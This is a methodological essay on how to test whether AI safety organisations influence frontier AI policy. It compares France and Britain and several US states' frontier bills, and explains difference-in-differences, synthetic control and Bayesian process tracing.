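# Comparing countries and US states to judge whether AI safety organisations change policy

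## What is being compared, and what would it show?

AI safety organisations work mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Some are research institutes, while others lobby legislators or organise protests. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many have tried to change how governments treat the most capable AI models, and both their supporters and critics credit them with considerable influence. That influence is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same government in the same year without them. The usual substitute is to compare places where they were active with places where they were not, such as Britain with France, or California with other US states.

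*Introduction to French AI Policy*, an online post from mid-2024, makes one such comparison. Its author, who had worked with the French government on AI governance since January of that year, tried to explain why France worried less about AI risks than the UK did. The author thought that influential sceptics could not be the whole explanation, since other countries had them too, and that France lacked prominent people raising the alarm. The French AI safety community had about 20 people, only one organisation (CeSIA, a new French centre for AI safety) focused strongly on reducing AI risks, and hardly anyone had made the case for safety to the government.

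The author expressed more confidence in the facts than in the interpretation. This is right, because we can check how many people worked on AI safety in France in 2024, but not what the French government would have done if there had been 200 of them.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The general hypothesis is that a larger safety presence leads a jurisdiction to adopt frontier AI policy that it would otherwise have adopted later, in a weaker form or never. Safety presence means the staff, money, lobbying and access to officials that AI safety organisations have in one place at one time. A jurisdiction is any country, state or union of states with its own power to make policy. The hypothesis is hard to test because we can't observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same place without the safety presence. France is useful here only as a stand-in for a Britain without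 its safety organisations, and it may be a poor one.

The organisations may have made no difference. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, reviewed two years of advocacy and doubted that it had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. Leicht even saw some damage, because the fight over SB 1047, California's failed first frontier bill, had left behind opponents who knew one another and knew which arguments worked. On that view, the effect of safety organisations' presence could be negative. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Those laws undercut part of Leicht's pessimism, but they do not refute the doubt about causation, because the three states might have acted anyway.

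Cause and effect could also run the other way, with officials becoming interested first and organisations going where they were welcome. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit that lobbies for frontier legislation in several states, suggested as much when its spokesman referred to "inbound interest" from elected officials in a statement to the Washington Examiner, reported in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The remark is weak evidence, because a lobbying group has an obvious reason to prefer looking invited. But the newspaper's evidence for the opposite reading is not strong either. It found that the Secure AI Project and another group, Encode, registered lobbyists in Nebraska only days before a state senator introduced a bill they favoured. The groups may have brought the senator the idea, but the timing fits equally well if the senator had wanted such a bill for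 months and the groups registered once they knew it was coming.

Finally, a third factor, called a confounder, may have produced both the safety organisations' presence and the policy. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 AI bills and found that states with younger populations, higher incomes and Democratic leanings introduced the most. If safety organisations also prefer to work in such states, presence and policy will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The location of AI companies is another possible confounder, since a state with many AI developers has more to regulate and is also likely to attract people who worry about them.

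These explanations can all be partly true of the same case. A legislator's existing interest may attract a lobbyist, who then changes what the bill requires.

### Which policies and which organisations count

Frontier AI policy covers laws, institutions and official positions aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models and their severe risks. The best-known American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Most laws of this type require developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says frontier regulation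 is converging on these frameworks.

Most AI laws do not address frontier AI. Utah's 2024 law on generative AI, for instance, makes companies tell people when they are interacting with a machine. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half of the US states by 1 July 2026, while only a handful of frontier measures advanced. A comparison that took all AI laws as its outcome would therefore mostly measure consumer protection.

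Frontier AI policy is not always separate from other AI policy. The bills that safety organisations supported in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in 2026 combined plans for catastrophic risks with plans for protecting children who use chatbots. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, a report on the committee hearing there, describes the sponsor, Senator Tanya Storer, speaking at length about teenagers who had taken their lives with a chatbot's encouragement. All three bills still count as frontier AI policy because each would have obliged large developers to publish plans for severe risks. But a legislator could have voted for one mainly to protect children, so support for the bills is an imprecise measure of concern about severe risks.

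Deciding which organisations count is harder. The Secure AI Project clearly fits the definition. In the press release *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, it describes its work as policy to reduce "risks of severe harm from advanced AI". Encode is a borderline case, because the same release describes it as a youth organisation for "human-centered AI" and lists a federal law against deepfake pornography among its successes. But Encode has also put much effort into frontier bills, and it was one of the official sponsors of California's SB 53, which means it was one of the outside groups formally backing the bill.

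It seems reasonable to count Encode as an AI safety organisation, but backing a frontier bill shouldn't be enough to qualify a group. If it were, every frontier bill with organised support would by definition have a safety organisation behind it, and the hypothesis could never be disproved. It is safer to classify groups by their stated aims and earlier work before looking at which bills they supported, and then to check whether the conclusion changes when the borderline groups are excluded.

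The organisations also differ in how they work. Inside work means advising officials, drafting text or lending staff to government. For example, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, reviewed the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the experts of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models prepared in consultation with Governor Gavin Newsom. Outside work means putting pressure on officials through the public. Encode paid for a poll on Utah's frontier bill and then for a mass-texting campaign urging voters to contact their representatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

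Campaigns leave traces that anyone can find, but advice to a minister may leave none, so a country whose safety organisations work mainly inside government can seem to have less safety activity than it does. Inside work also depends on officials being willing to take part, so it is the kind of activity most likely to arise where officials are already interested.

### How to measure safety presence

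The French figure of about 20 is a headcount, the simplest measure available, and it covers a community rather than only paid policy staff. The count of one organisation also depended on which groups qualified. A reader who worked at PauseAI France replied under the post that this group, soon to become an official non-profit, was writing a rebuttal to the government's AI committee. The post also mentions The Future Society, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe that had some influence in France, though France was not a priority for it.

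Counting AI safety advocates by where they live can miss all of their work in a US state. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025 and testified to the Nebraska committee in February 2026. In April Doris briefed Tennessee's AI advisory council, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). A count of residents would miss this work in all three states, and a count of states with a safety lobbyist would include one person three times.

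Funding is also hard to assign to a particular country or state. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, not counting staff time, which the Washington Examiner considered a large sum for a state capital. The Future of Life Institute's total is about 12,000 times larger, but it doesn't show whether any of the money was spent in Nebraska. Such totals indicate what an organisation could do somewhere, but measuring its presence in a place requires figures for its spending there, which few organisations publish.

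Lobbying registers name lobbyists and are good evidence of when a group arrived in a place, but they are poor evidence of how much it did there. The Virginia record in VPAP's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action* is typical. It lists one lobbyist, the group's policy director, who registered on 11 December 2025 from an address in Washington, D.C. It gives the subject only as "artificial intelligence" and doesn't show which bill the lobbyist discussed, with whom, or whether any meeting took place.

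Access to ministers and legislators is the measure closest to what the hypothesis is about, but the other side's access matters too. The French government's committee on generative AI, set up in September 2023, included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral. *Introduction to French AI Policy* describes both as notable sceptics of catastrophic risk. Twenty safety advocates facing a committee with such members are in a weaker position than twenty with no opposition. Access is also a flawed measure because governments grant it. A minister who already worries about AI will invite people who share the worry, so a measure of access partly measures the official attention it is supposed to explain.

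Any measure of AI safety organisations' presence in a state should specify a date. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, announced that it would hire staff to work on state policy, including frontier risks, across all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). If it does, few states, if any, will lack a safety presence after 2026, so the most useful comparisons between US states are those that use data from before then.

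No single measure of safety presence is good enough to rank places finely. When several measures agree, it is defensible to divide places roughly into those with more safety presence and those with less. For example, several measures suggest that France had little in mid-2024.

### Five stages of policy

A claim that safety organisations "changed policy" also needs to specify how far the policy got. Five steps are enough for most purposes:

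1. Official attention: a minister, legislator or public body takes up severe AI risk in a speech, summit, hearing or commissioned report.
2. Introduction: a legislator or government puts forward a bill.
3. Passage: the legislature approves it.
4. Enactment: the bill becomes law, in US states usually with the governor's signature.
5. Strength of content: the duties that remain in the law after all amendments.

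Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues used a similar scale in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024). They gave a state 0 if it had no AI bill, 1 if a bill was introduced, 2 if it passed one chamber, 3 if it passed both and 4 if the governor approved it. Their scale doesn't measure attention before a bill exists or what the final text requires, and advocates might have most effect on those two things.

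Institutions fit the scale less well than bills do. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023 without passing a law, and according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) the British approach was still non-statutory in February 2025. A working institute with staff is more than attention, but a later government could abolish it more easily than it could repeal a statute.

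Utah's HB 286 shows why the stage matters. The bill would have required the largest AI companies to write, publish and follow safety and child-protection plans. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026, after the Secure AI Project and Encode had registered lobbyists in the state. Both groups praised the bill in his press release, which credits "extensive input" from AI experts and child safety groups. On 12 February the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill in a one-page memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Days later the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

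Whether Utah suggests that safety organisations change policy depends on whether the outcome measured is introduction or enactment, and either is a reasonable choice. A bill was introduced there, which is at least consistent with the organisations having had influence, but it was not enacted, so the law is the same as it would have been had nobody lobbied. Introducing a bill takes one willing legislator, and an organisation that searches for one will often succeed, while enacting it takes majorities in two chambers and a governor who does not veto it. Most bills also fail. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), drawing on a legislative tracker, reports that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, or 12 per cent. One failed bill is therefore weak evidence that its supporters had no influence.

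Statistical evidence suggests that different factors affect whether AI bills are introduced and whether they become law. Parinandi and colleagues found a positive but statistically weak association between full Democratic control of a state's government and the adoption of AI laws, and practically no association between such control and the introduction of AI bills. A comparison that pools the two stages could therefore attribute an effect of party control to safety organisations, or the reverse.

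Comparing the content of laws can distinguish two that score the same on a scale ending at enactment. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act or replace its entire text with that of California's law, SB 53. The compromise replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Before SB 53 passed, its maximum civil penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

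Illinois went further than either. Its SB 315 was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Secure AI Project supported the bill. California passed SB 813, on outside verification, in September 2026, but developers don't have to use the verifiers it creates (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

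### Eight jurisdictions as of December 2026

The table below applies these definitions to the jurisdictions that come up most often in the argument. For Britain it lists the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published an analysis of British AI regulation, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). For New York it uses the final text that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, described in the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The dates for the failed bills come from the legislative trackers LegiList (*LB 1083*, 2026) for Nebraska, and LegiScan (*TN HB1898*, 2026) and BillTrack50 (2026) for Tennessee.

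| Jurisdiction | Known safety presence | Main frontier measure | Stage reached | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Centre for the Governance of AI, among others; no headcount comparable to the French one | AI Security Institute | Working institution; no statute as of February 2025 | *From Turing to Tomorrow*; *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* |
| France | About 20 people and one dedicated organisation in mid-2024 | EU AI Act; national AI evaluation centre | Act passed at EU level; centre announced in 2024 | *Introduction to French AI Policy*; Leicht |
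| California | Encode and Secure AI Project, both sponsors of the bill | SB 53 | Enacted in 2025, after weakening | California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee; AEI |
| New York | Unquantified | RAISE Act | Enacted; final text signed March 2026 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; MultiState |
| Illinois | Secure AI Project supported the bill | SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with outside audits | WIRED; Morrison Foerster |
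| Utah | Encode and Secure AI Project lobbyists, a poll, a texting campaign | HB 286 | Introduced; no final House vote | Washington Examiner; Utah Public Radio |
| Nebraska | Encode and Secure AI Project lobbyists; nearly $50,000 in early 2026 | LB 1083 | Introduced; indefinitely postponed 17 April 2026 | Washington Examiner; LegiList |
| Tennessee | Encode and Secure AI Project lobbyists; a public campaign | HB 1898 | Passed the House; Senate companion dead 24 April 2026 | Washington Examiner; LegiScan; BillTrack50 |

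"Unquantified" for New York does not mean zero. No American row records a state where safety organisations were absent, so these six states cannot show what happens without them. They do show that the organisations' presence was not enough, since the same two groups backed bills in California, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and only California's became law. Party is the obvious alternative explanation, because Democratic governors signed all three enacted laws and Republicans controlled the three states where the bills died.

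A more informative comparison would hold politics and wealth roughly constant. Denford and colleagues name six states with younger populations, high incomes and Democratic control: California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. According to the AEI count of October 2026, only the first three have frontier AI laws. Age, income and party therefore cannot explain the split within this group. The presence of safety organisations might explain it, if that presence differed between the states with laws and those without, but so might the AI industry's importance in each state or the ambitions of a single legislator.

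As of December 2026, no published study appears to have statistically estimated how the presence of AI safety organisations affects frontier AI policy. The closest studies cover AI legislation in general and leave out advocacy groups. Parinandi and colleagues tested economic conditions, education, party control, ideology and neighbouring states' example, but their data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT and any of the laws in the table. Denford and colleagues used age, income, poverty and party. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* examines passage using factors that include economic conditions and workforce skills. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) attributes adoption to economic capacity and professional institutions.

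Adding a column for the presence of safety organisations to one of these datasets would not be enough. The 50 states have enacted only three frontier laws, which is too few to estimate much about the organisations' effect after controlling for party and wealth. Introduced bills are more numerous and would support a better estimate, but only of the effect on whether bills are introduced, which requires persuading just one legislator.

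## When can another place stand in for what would have happened?

Statisticians define counterfactuals precisely by giving every place and date two potential outcomes: the policy with AI safety organisations present and the policy without them. The organisations' effect is the difference between the two. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), a guide for researchers who study single states or countries, concludes that evaluating a policy means estimating the outcome that nobody observed.

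The effect of safety organisations can change over time. Suppose they bring about a law in 2025 that the country would otherwise have adopted in 2028. The effect is large in 2026 and gone by 2029, so two people who measure it in different years can get different answers and both be right. The effect also depends on what the organisations' staff would have done otherwise. If the organisations had never existed, some staff might have joined the civil service and argued for the same law there. Anyone who claims that the organisations had influence should specify whether they are imagining a country without these people or one where they had other jobs.

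Another place is a good stand-in to the extent that its policy matches what policy would have been in the place being studied without AI safety organisations. Nobody can check this match directly, so the case for any stand-in rests on assumptions.

### Mill's method of difference

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning behind such comparisons in *A System of Logic*. His method of difference needs two cases that share every circumstance except one. If an effect occurs only in the case with the extra circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. In one of his examples, a man is shot through the heart and dies. The wound must have killed him, because he was in full health immediately before and nothing else had changed. An experimenter can create such pairs by changing one thing quickly and leaving the rest alone, but Mill thought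 that they very seldom occur in nature.

He thought the method hopeless for nations. His example was that testing whether protective tariffs make a country rich would require two nations alike in everything except their tariffs. But laws have causes too, and two nations that agreed in everything except commercial policy "would agree also in that". The same objection applies to safety organisations. If one country has many and an otherwise similar country has few, something caused that difference, and it may also have affected policy independently of the organisations.

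An imperfect match can still be useful, though Mill is right that a perfect one is impossible. Its usefulness depends on whether the reason safety organisations are more active in one place also affects policy there. Suppose a donor funds a group in one state because she lives there. Her address has little to do with what the legislature would have done without the group, so a similar state without such a donor is a fair stand-in. If she chose the state because a senator there had already promised a bill, the comparison fails, however similar the two states are in population and income. This problem is called selection of targets, the tendency of organisations to work where they already expect to succeed. It is probably the most serious threat to any comparison of lobbying, because picking promising targets is part of a lobbyist's job.

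Adding comparison places helps less than one might expect, because each may lack a different condition that the law needs. Suppose state A has many AI companies, a Democratic legislature and active safety organisations, and passes a frontier law. State B has the companies but a Republican legislature, while state C has a Democratic legislature but no companies. Neither B nor C has safety organisations or a law. B and C suggest that neither the companies nor the legislature is enough alone, but the two together may be enough, and only A has both. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the organisations explain A's law. Mill made this objection about a protectionist nation richer than two free-trading ones, since it might have combined more favourable circumstances than either of them.

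### Most-similar and most-different cases

Political scientists choose cases in two ways that resemble Mill's methods. One is the most-similar design, which compares places that differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise as alike as possible in relevant respects, to see whether the outcome differs too. Comparing Britain with France is an attempt at this, since both are rich European democracies with national AI ambitions. As Mill recognised, a difference that nobody thought to measure may be responsible for the result.

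A most-different design compares places that differ in nearly everything but share an outcome, and looks for what else they share. If a small Asian state, a large American one and a European country all adopted frontier rules, and all had active safety organisations, we might suspect that the organisations were the cause. This is Mill's method of agreement, which he rated even lower for comparing nations. It works only if an effect can have just one cause, which Mill had assumed at the outset to simplify his exposition. If a government can adopt frontier rules after a scandal, under pressure from a trading partner or at the urging of safety organisations, the three adopters may have acted for three different reasons.

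The method can still show that a cause is unnecessary. If one government adopted frontier rules without any safety organisations present, that would prove that adoption doesn't require them, though they may still have contributed to it elsewhere. A most-different design that looks only at adopters also leaves out every place where safety organisations were active but the government adopted no such rules.

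Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, a standard teaching text in political science, sees great value in designs that match and contrast a few cases, but says their contribution to causal inference "urgently needs to be supplemented by within-case analysis". That seems right for both designs here. They help researchers decide where to look and rule out simple explanations, but are too weak to show on their own whether an organisation changed policy.

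### Difference-in-differences

When two places are compared at one moment, any lasting difference between them can be mistaken for an effect. A country with a long habit of regulating technology may have stricter AI rules than its neighbour whether or not anyone lobbies for them. Difference-in-differences addresses this by comparing changes instead of levels. It takes the change in one place and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison place. Abadie mentions a well-known example, Card and Krueger's 1994 study of how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected employment in fast-food restaurants, which used neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison.

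Suppose safety organisations become active in place A and not in place B, and that each place has a policy score before and after. Four quantities determine what an observer sees:

- *a* is the change in A's score that would have happened anyway.
- *b* is the change in B's score that would have happened if nobody had been active in A.
- *T* is the true effect of the safety organisations on A's score.
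- *s* is the spillover, meaning the effect of activity in A on B's score.

The observed change in A is *a* + *T*, and the observed change in B is *b* + *s*. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives:

Estimate = (*a* + *T*) − (*b* + *s*) = *T* + (*a* − *b*) − *s*

In words, the estimate equals the true effect in A, plus any difference between the trends the two places would have followed anyway, minus any spillover to B. The method therefore requires *a* to equal *b*, a condition economists call parallel trends, and *s* to be zero. The starting score must also predate any effect of the organisations. If they had been quietly advising officials for a year before that score was measured, it would already include part of their effect, and the estimate would leave that part out. Abadie's remedy is to move the start date to before any early effect is likely.

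The table below uses an invented example to show how much these conditions matter. Scores follow the five policy stages, from 1 for official attention to 5 for a law with strong content. A moves from 1 to 4 by enacting a law, while B moves from 1 to 2 when someone introduces a bill, so the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 stages. Only the unobserved quantities differ between rows.

| What would have happened | Trend difference (*a* − *b*) | Spillover to B (*s*) | True effect in A (*T*) |
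|---|---|---|---|
| Both places would have risen by 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A would have risen by 2 anyway, B by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A would have risen by 3 anyway, B by 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A would have stayed at 1, B would have risen by 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both would have stayed at 1; B copied A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A would have risen by 1, B would have stayed at 1; B copied A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both would have risen by 2; A's example put B off | 0 | −1 | 1 |

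The true effect ranges from zero to three stages across the rows, and the four observed scores are not enough to tell which row is correct. The estimate in the sixth row is right only because two errors cancel.

The direction of an error is sometimes easier to judge than its size. If B copied A, the estimate is too low, so correcting it would leave a positive result positive. Abadie reasons this way about a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West German incomes. If reunification also hurt neighbours such as Austria, which was part of the comparison, the true damage to West Germany was larger than the estimate. Spillover also makes it harder to choose B. Close neighbours tend to have trends more like A's because they face the same events, but they are also the most likely to copy A.

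Parallel trends can fail even when nothing about the two places changes. In Abadie's more general model, a place's outcome depends on a common trend, its observed and unobserved traits, and temporary shocks. The importance of each trait may vary from year to year, and difference-in-differences removes the effect of an unobserved trait only if its importance stays constant. The importance of where AI companies are located may well have changed. Having many AI developers probably made little difference to a state's legislation in 2021, and much more after the release of ChatGPT. The companies were already there, but a state with many of them would have started to diverge from the others in 2023 even with no safety organisations in the country.

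The scoring is also a problem, because the five stages have an order but no natural distances between them. Nobody knows whether the step from a bill to an enacted law is as large as the step from attention to a bill. If enactment scored 10 instead of 4, the estimate would be 8. A would still be ahead, because both places started at the same stage. When places start at different stages, the choice of scores can change whether the estimate is positive or negative. Reporting which stage each place reached is therefore better than giving an average effect to one decimal place.

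### What to hold constant

Researchers often try to make trends more alike by comparing only places that share some characteristic, such as party control or wealth. This helps when the characteristic is a confounder, but if the safety organisations brought it about, holding it constant removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure.

Suppose there are 100 places with safety organisations and 100 otherwise identical places without them. The organisations work entirely by persuading ministers to take severe AI risk seriously. The minister is concerned in 80 of the places with organisations and in 20 of the places without. Half of the governments with a concerned minister pass a frontier law, compared with one in ten of the others. The places with organisations pass 42 laws (40 where the minister is concerned and 2 where not), and the places without pass 18 (10 and 8). The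 organisations therefore account for 24 extra laws.

Now suppose a researcher controls for ministerial concern. Half of the places with a concerned minister pass a law, and a tenth of the others do. Within each group, the share is the same with or without safety organisations. The researcher therefore finds no effect, although the organisations more than doubled the number of laws.

The result can be even worse if ministers also become concerned for other reasons. Suppose that, in countries without safety organisations, ministers mostly become concerned because the country has a large AI industry, which itself makes a law more likely. Countries with concerned ministers but no safety organisations will then tend to be ones that were already likely to legislate. Comparing them with countries that have both could make it look as if safety organisations reduce the chance of a law.

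Abadie's method requires the factors used for matching to be unaffected by the intervention. In practice, whether a factor qualifies depends mostly on when it is measured. A minister's concern about AI before the organisations arrived is a confounder, since it may have attracted them, and should be included in the comparison. The same minister's concern two years later should be left out because it may be a result of the organisations' work. Party control and average income are less of a problem, since a safety organisation is unlikely to have much effect on either.

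### Mixing several places into one

Often no single place is a good match. Synthetic control, a method that Abadie developed with Javier Gardeazabal and others, replaces the single comparison place with a weighted average of several. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A computer chooses them to make the average resemble the place being studied as closely as possible before the intervention, both in the outcome and in other factors that predict it. The estimated effect is the difference in the outcome between the place and this average after the intervention.

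One of the method's best-known applications, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimates that by 2000 annual cigarette sales per person in California were about 26 packs lower than they would have been without the large tobacco control programme the state adopted in 1988. In another, the study of German reunification, the stand-in for West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. This mixture followed West German income per head closely from 1960 to 1990, which a simple average of rich countries did not. When the researchers pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the mixture kept tracking West Germany through the 1980s and a gap still appeared only around 1990. Dropping any one of the five countries did not change the main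 conclusion.

Those checks relied on thirty years of income figures, and frontier AI policy has no comparable record. Before 2023 almost every government would have scored zero on any scale of frontier AI policy. Any mixture of states would therefore match California's earlier record perfectly, so we couldn't use the fit to tell which mixture is right. Abadie warns that a close match over a few periods can be spurious, and that the risk grows with the number of candidate places. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022) make preventing this kind of over-fitting central to their advice for researchers in *Synthetic Controls in Action*.

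One could instead match states on other things, such as how early each passed laws on data privacy or social media. Abadie recommends adding strong predictors of the outcome when the record of past outcomes is short. But it is unclear how well a state's privacy record predicts what it would do about catastrophic risks from AI, and there is no long history of frontier AI laws to test this against.

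California poses a separate problem. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so if a state has more leading AI companies than any other, no weighted average of other states can match it on that measure. Abadie and his co-authors advise against using the method when the fit is poor. The comparison places must also be free of the intervention, and fewer qualify each year as safety organisations expand into new states.

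Even researchers who can't use the full method should follow this literature's practice of choosing the comparison places and their weights before looking at the later outcomes. Someone who already knows what every country did can usually find a comparison that makes safety organisations look either decisive or irrelevant.

### Could the pattern be chance?

Suppose there are *N* places, that *k* of them have a safety presence, that *m* of the *N* adopt a frontier law, and that all *m* adopters are among the *k*. If safety presence had nothing to do with adoption, how often would this happen by luck? Write C(*k*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* places out of *k*. There are C(*N*, *m*) possible sets of adopters, and C(*k*, *m*) of them lie entirely within the places that have a safety presence. If every set is equally likely, the probability is:

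C(*k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

Suppose that three of ten places adopt a law and that four of the ten have a safety presence. If adoption were unrelated to safety presence, the chance that all three adopters would have one is 4/120, or about 3 per cent. If eight of the ten places had a safety presence, the chance would be 56/120, or 47 per cent. When organisations are active almost everywhere, finding them in every place that passes a law is not surprising.

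The formula requires several assumptions, and each of them is doubtful for AI policy.

Every place must be equally likely to adopt. Suppose the four places with safety organisations are also rich and home to AI companies, and that this alone makes each of them three times as likely as any other place to be the next adopter. The probability that all three adopters come from the four is then 12/18 × 9/15 × 6/12, or 20 per cent. That is six times the original figure, even though the organisations had no effect. A similar test for synthetic controls ranks the estimated effect in the place of interest against effects estimated for the comparison places as if they had received the intervention. Abadie notes that this becomes a classical randomisation test when chance decides which place receives the intervention, which he calls "a rather improbable setting" for states and countries.

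If the second and third adopters copied the first, only one decision was independent. A single adopter has a 40 per cent chance of falling among the four, so that result would not be remarkable.

The list should include only places that might plausibly have adopted such a law. Adding 40 places that were never going to legislate raises *N* from 10 to 50 and cuts the probability from 3 per cent to 0.02 per cent, without making the evidence any stronger.

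**Definitions fixed in advance.** Someone who decides what counts as a safety presence after seeing which places adopted can always make the pattern perfect.

The formula also applies only when every adopter has a safety organisation. If any adopter lacks one, the calculation must add the probabilities of all patterns at least as lopsided as the observed one. A small probability is evidence against luck, but not against the possibility that the organisations chose places already likely to adopt the policy.

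### Adding evidence from inside a case

Comparisons leave out what happened inside each government. Process evidence consists of dates, drafts, records of meetings and other traces of how a decision came about. Collier sorts it into four tests according to what passing or failing would imply:

- A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. If a safety organisation first contacted the government after the text of a law was final, it did not shape the text.
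- A smoking gun confirms a hypothesis, although its absence does not refute it. An email in which a legislator accepts an organisation's draft clause would be close to one.
- A straw in the wind shifts the balance only slightly. Lobbyists who register in Nebraska days before a senator introduces the bill they favour are an example.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals. Such evidence is rare.

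Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop these categories because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, and they prefer to use Bayes' rule directly. For any piece of evidence, one asks how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and if a rival were true. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds of the hypothesis against the rival by this ratio gives the new odds.

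Bayes' rule applies to comparisons between places. Suppose laws appeared only where safety organisations were active, and this pattern has a probability of 0.8 if the organisations influenced policy and 0.5 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Someone who began with even odds that the organisations influenced policy should move to odds of 1.6 to 1, a modest rise in probability from 50 to about 62 per cent.

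The figure of 0.5 combines different explanations that all count as "no influence". Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a hypothesis with concrete rivals instead. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. In the AI case, suppose the two rivals to influence are that company location drove both the laws and the organisations' presence, and that the pattern is an accident. If these rivals are equally likely, and the pattern has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, the average is the 0.5 used above. The pattern favours influence over accident by 4 to 1, but the ratio against company location is 1, so the pattern doesn't distinguish influence from company location.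 Comparisons between places are usually much better at ruling out luck than at ruling out a confounder that predicts the same pattern.

Process evidence can help where the comparison does not. Suppose the probability of finding the email about the draft clause is 0.3 if the organisation had influence and 0.03 under either rival explanation. Finding it would multiply the odds of influence by 10, from 1.6:1 to 16:1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. If a careful search finds no such email, the odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.97 and fall only to about 1.15:1. Failing to find an email is weak evidence against influence because most influence leaves none.

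Multiplying ratios in this way may count the same fact twice unless each new probability takes the earlier evidence into account. For example, two newspaper reports that rely on the same lobbyist's account provide little more evidence than one.

The hypotheses should also exclude one another. "The organisation had influence" and "the governor wanted a law anyway" don't, because both can be true. Fairfield and Charman discuss a similar case, in which presidents may have broken their promises on trade both to serve voters and to enrich themselves. They solve this by listing graded possibilities, from mostly one motive to mostly the other. For a frontier AI law, the options might be that without the organisations it would have passed unchanged, passed in a weaker form, passed years later, or not passed at all.

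All these probabilities are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves substantial arbitrariness. One of their suggestions is to report the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. This is sensible for AI policy, where people start with very different views of how much lobbyists matter. Reporting the ratios also shows where readers disagree about the evidence. For example, two people may accept the same email as genuine and differ only over how often legislators accept a draft clause for a law they had already decided to pass.

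*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) offers a formal framework for learning from statistical patterns and case evidence together. With only a handful of frontier laws, the evidence probably can't support anything more formal than multiplying odds. Statistical patterns and case evidence cannot replace each other. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, says that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. The email might prove that a safety organisation wrote a clause, but a law professor or a legislator's own staff might have written something similar if it had not. The best evidence on that comes from places where no safety organisation was there to offer a draft.

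## What have comparisons between places shown about earlier movements?

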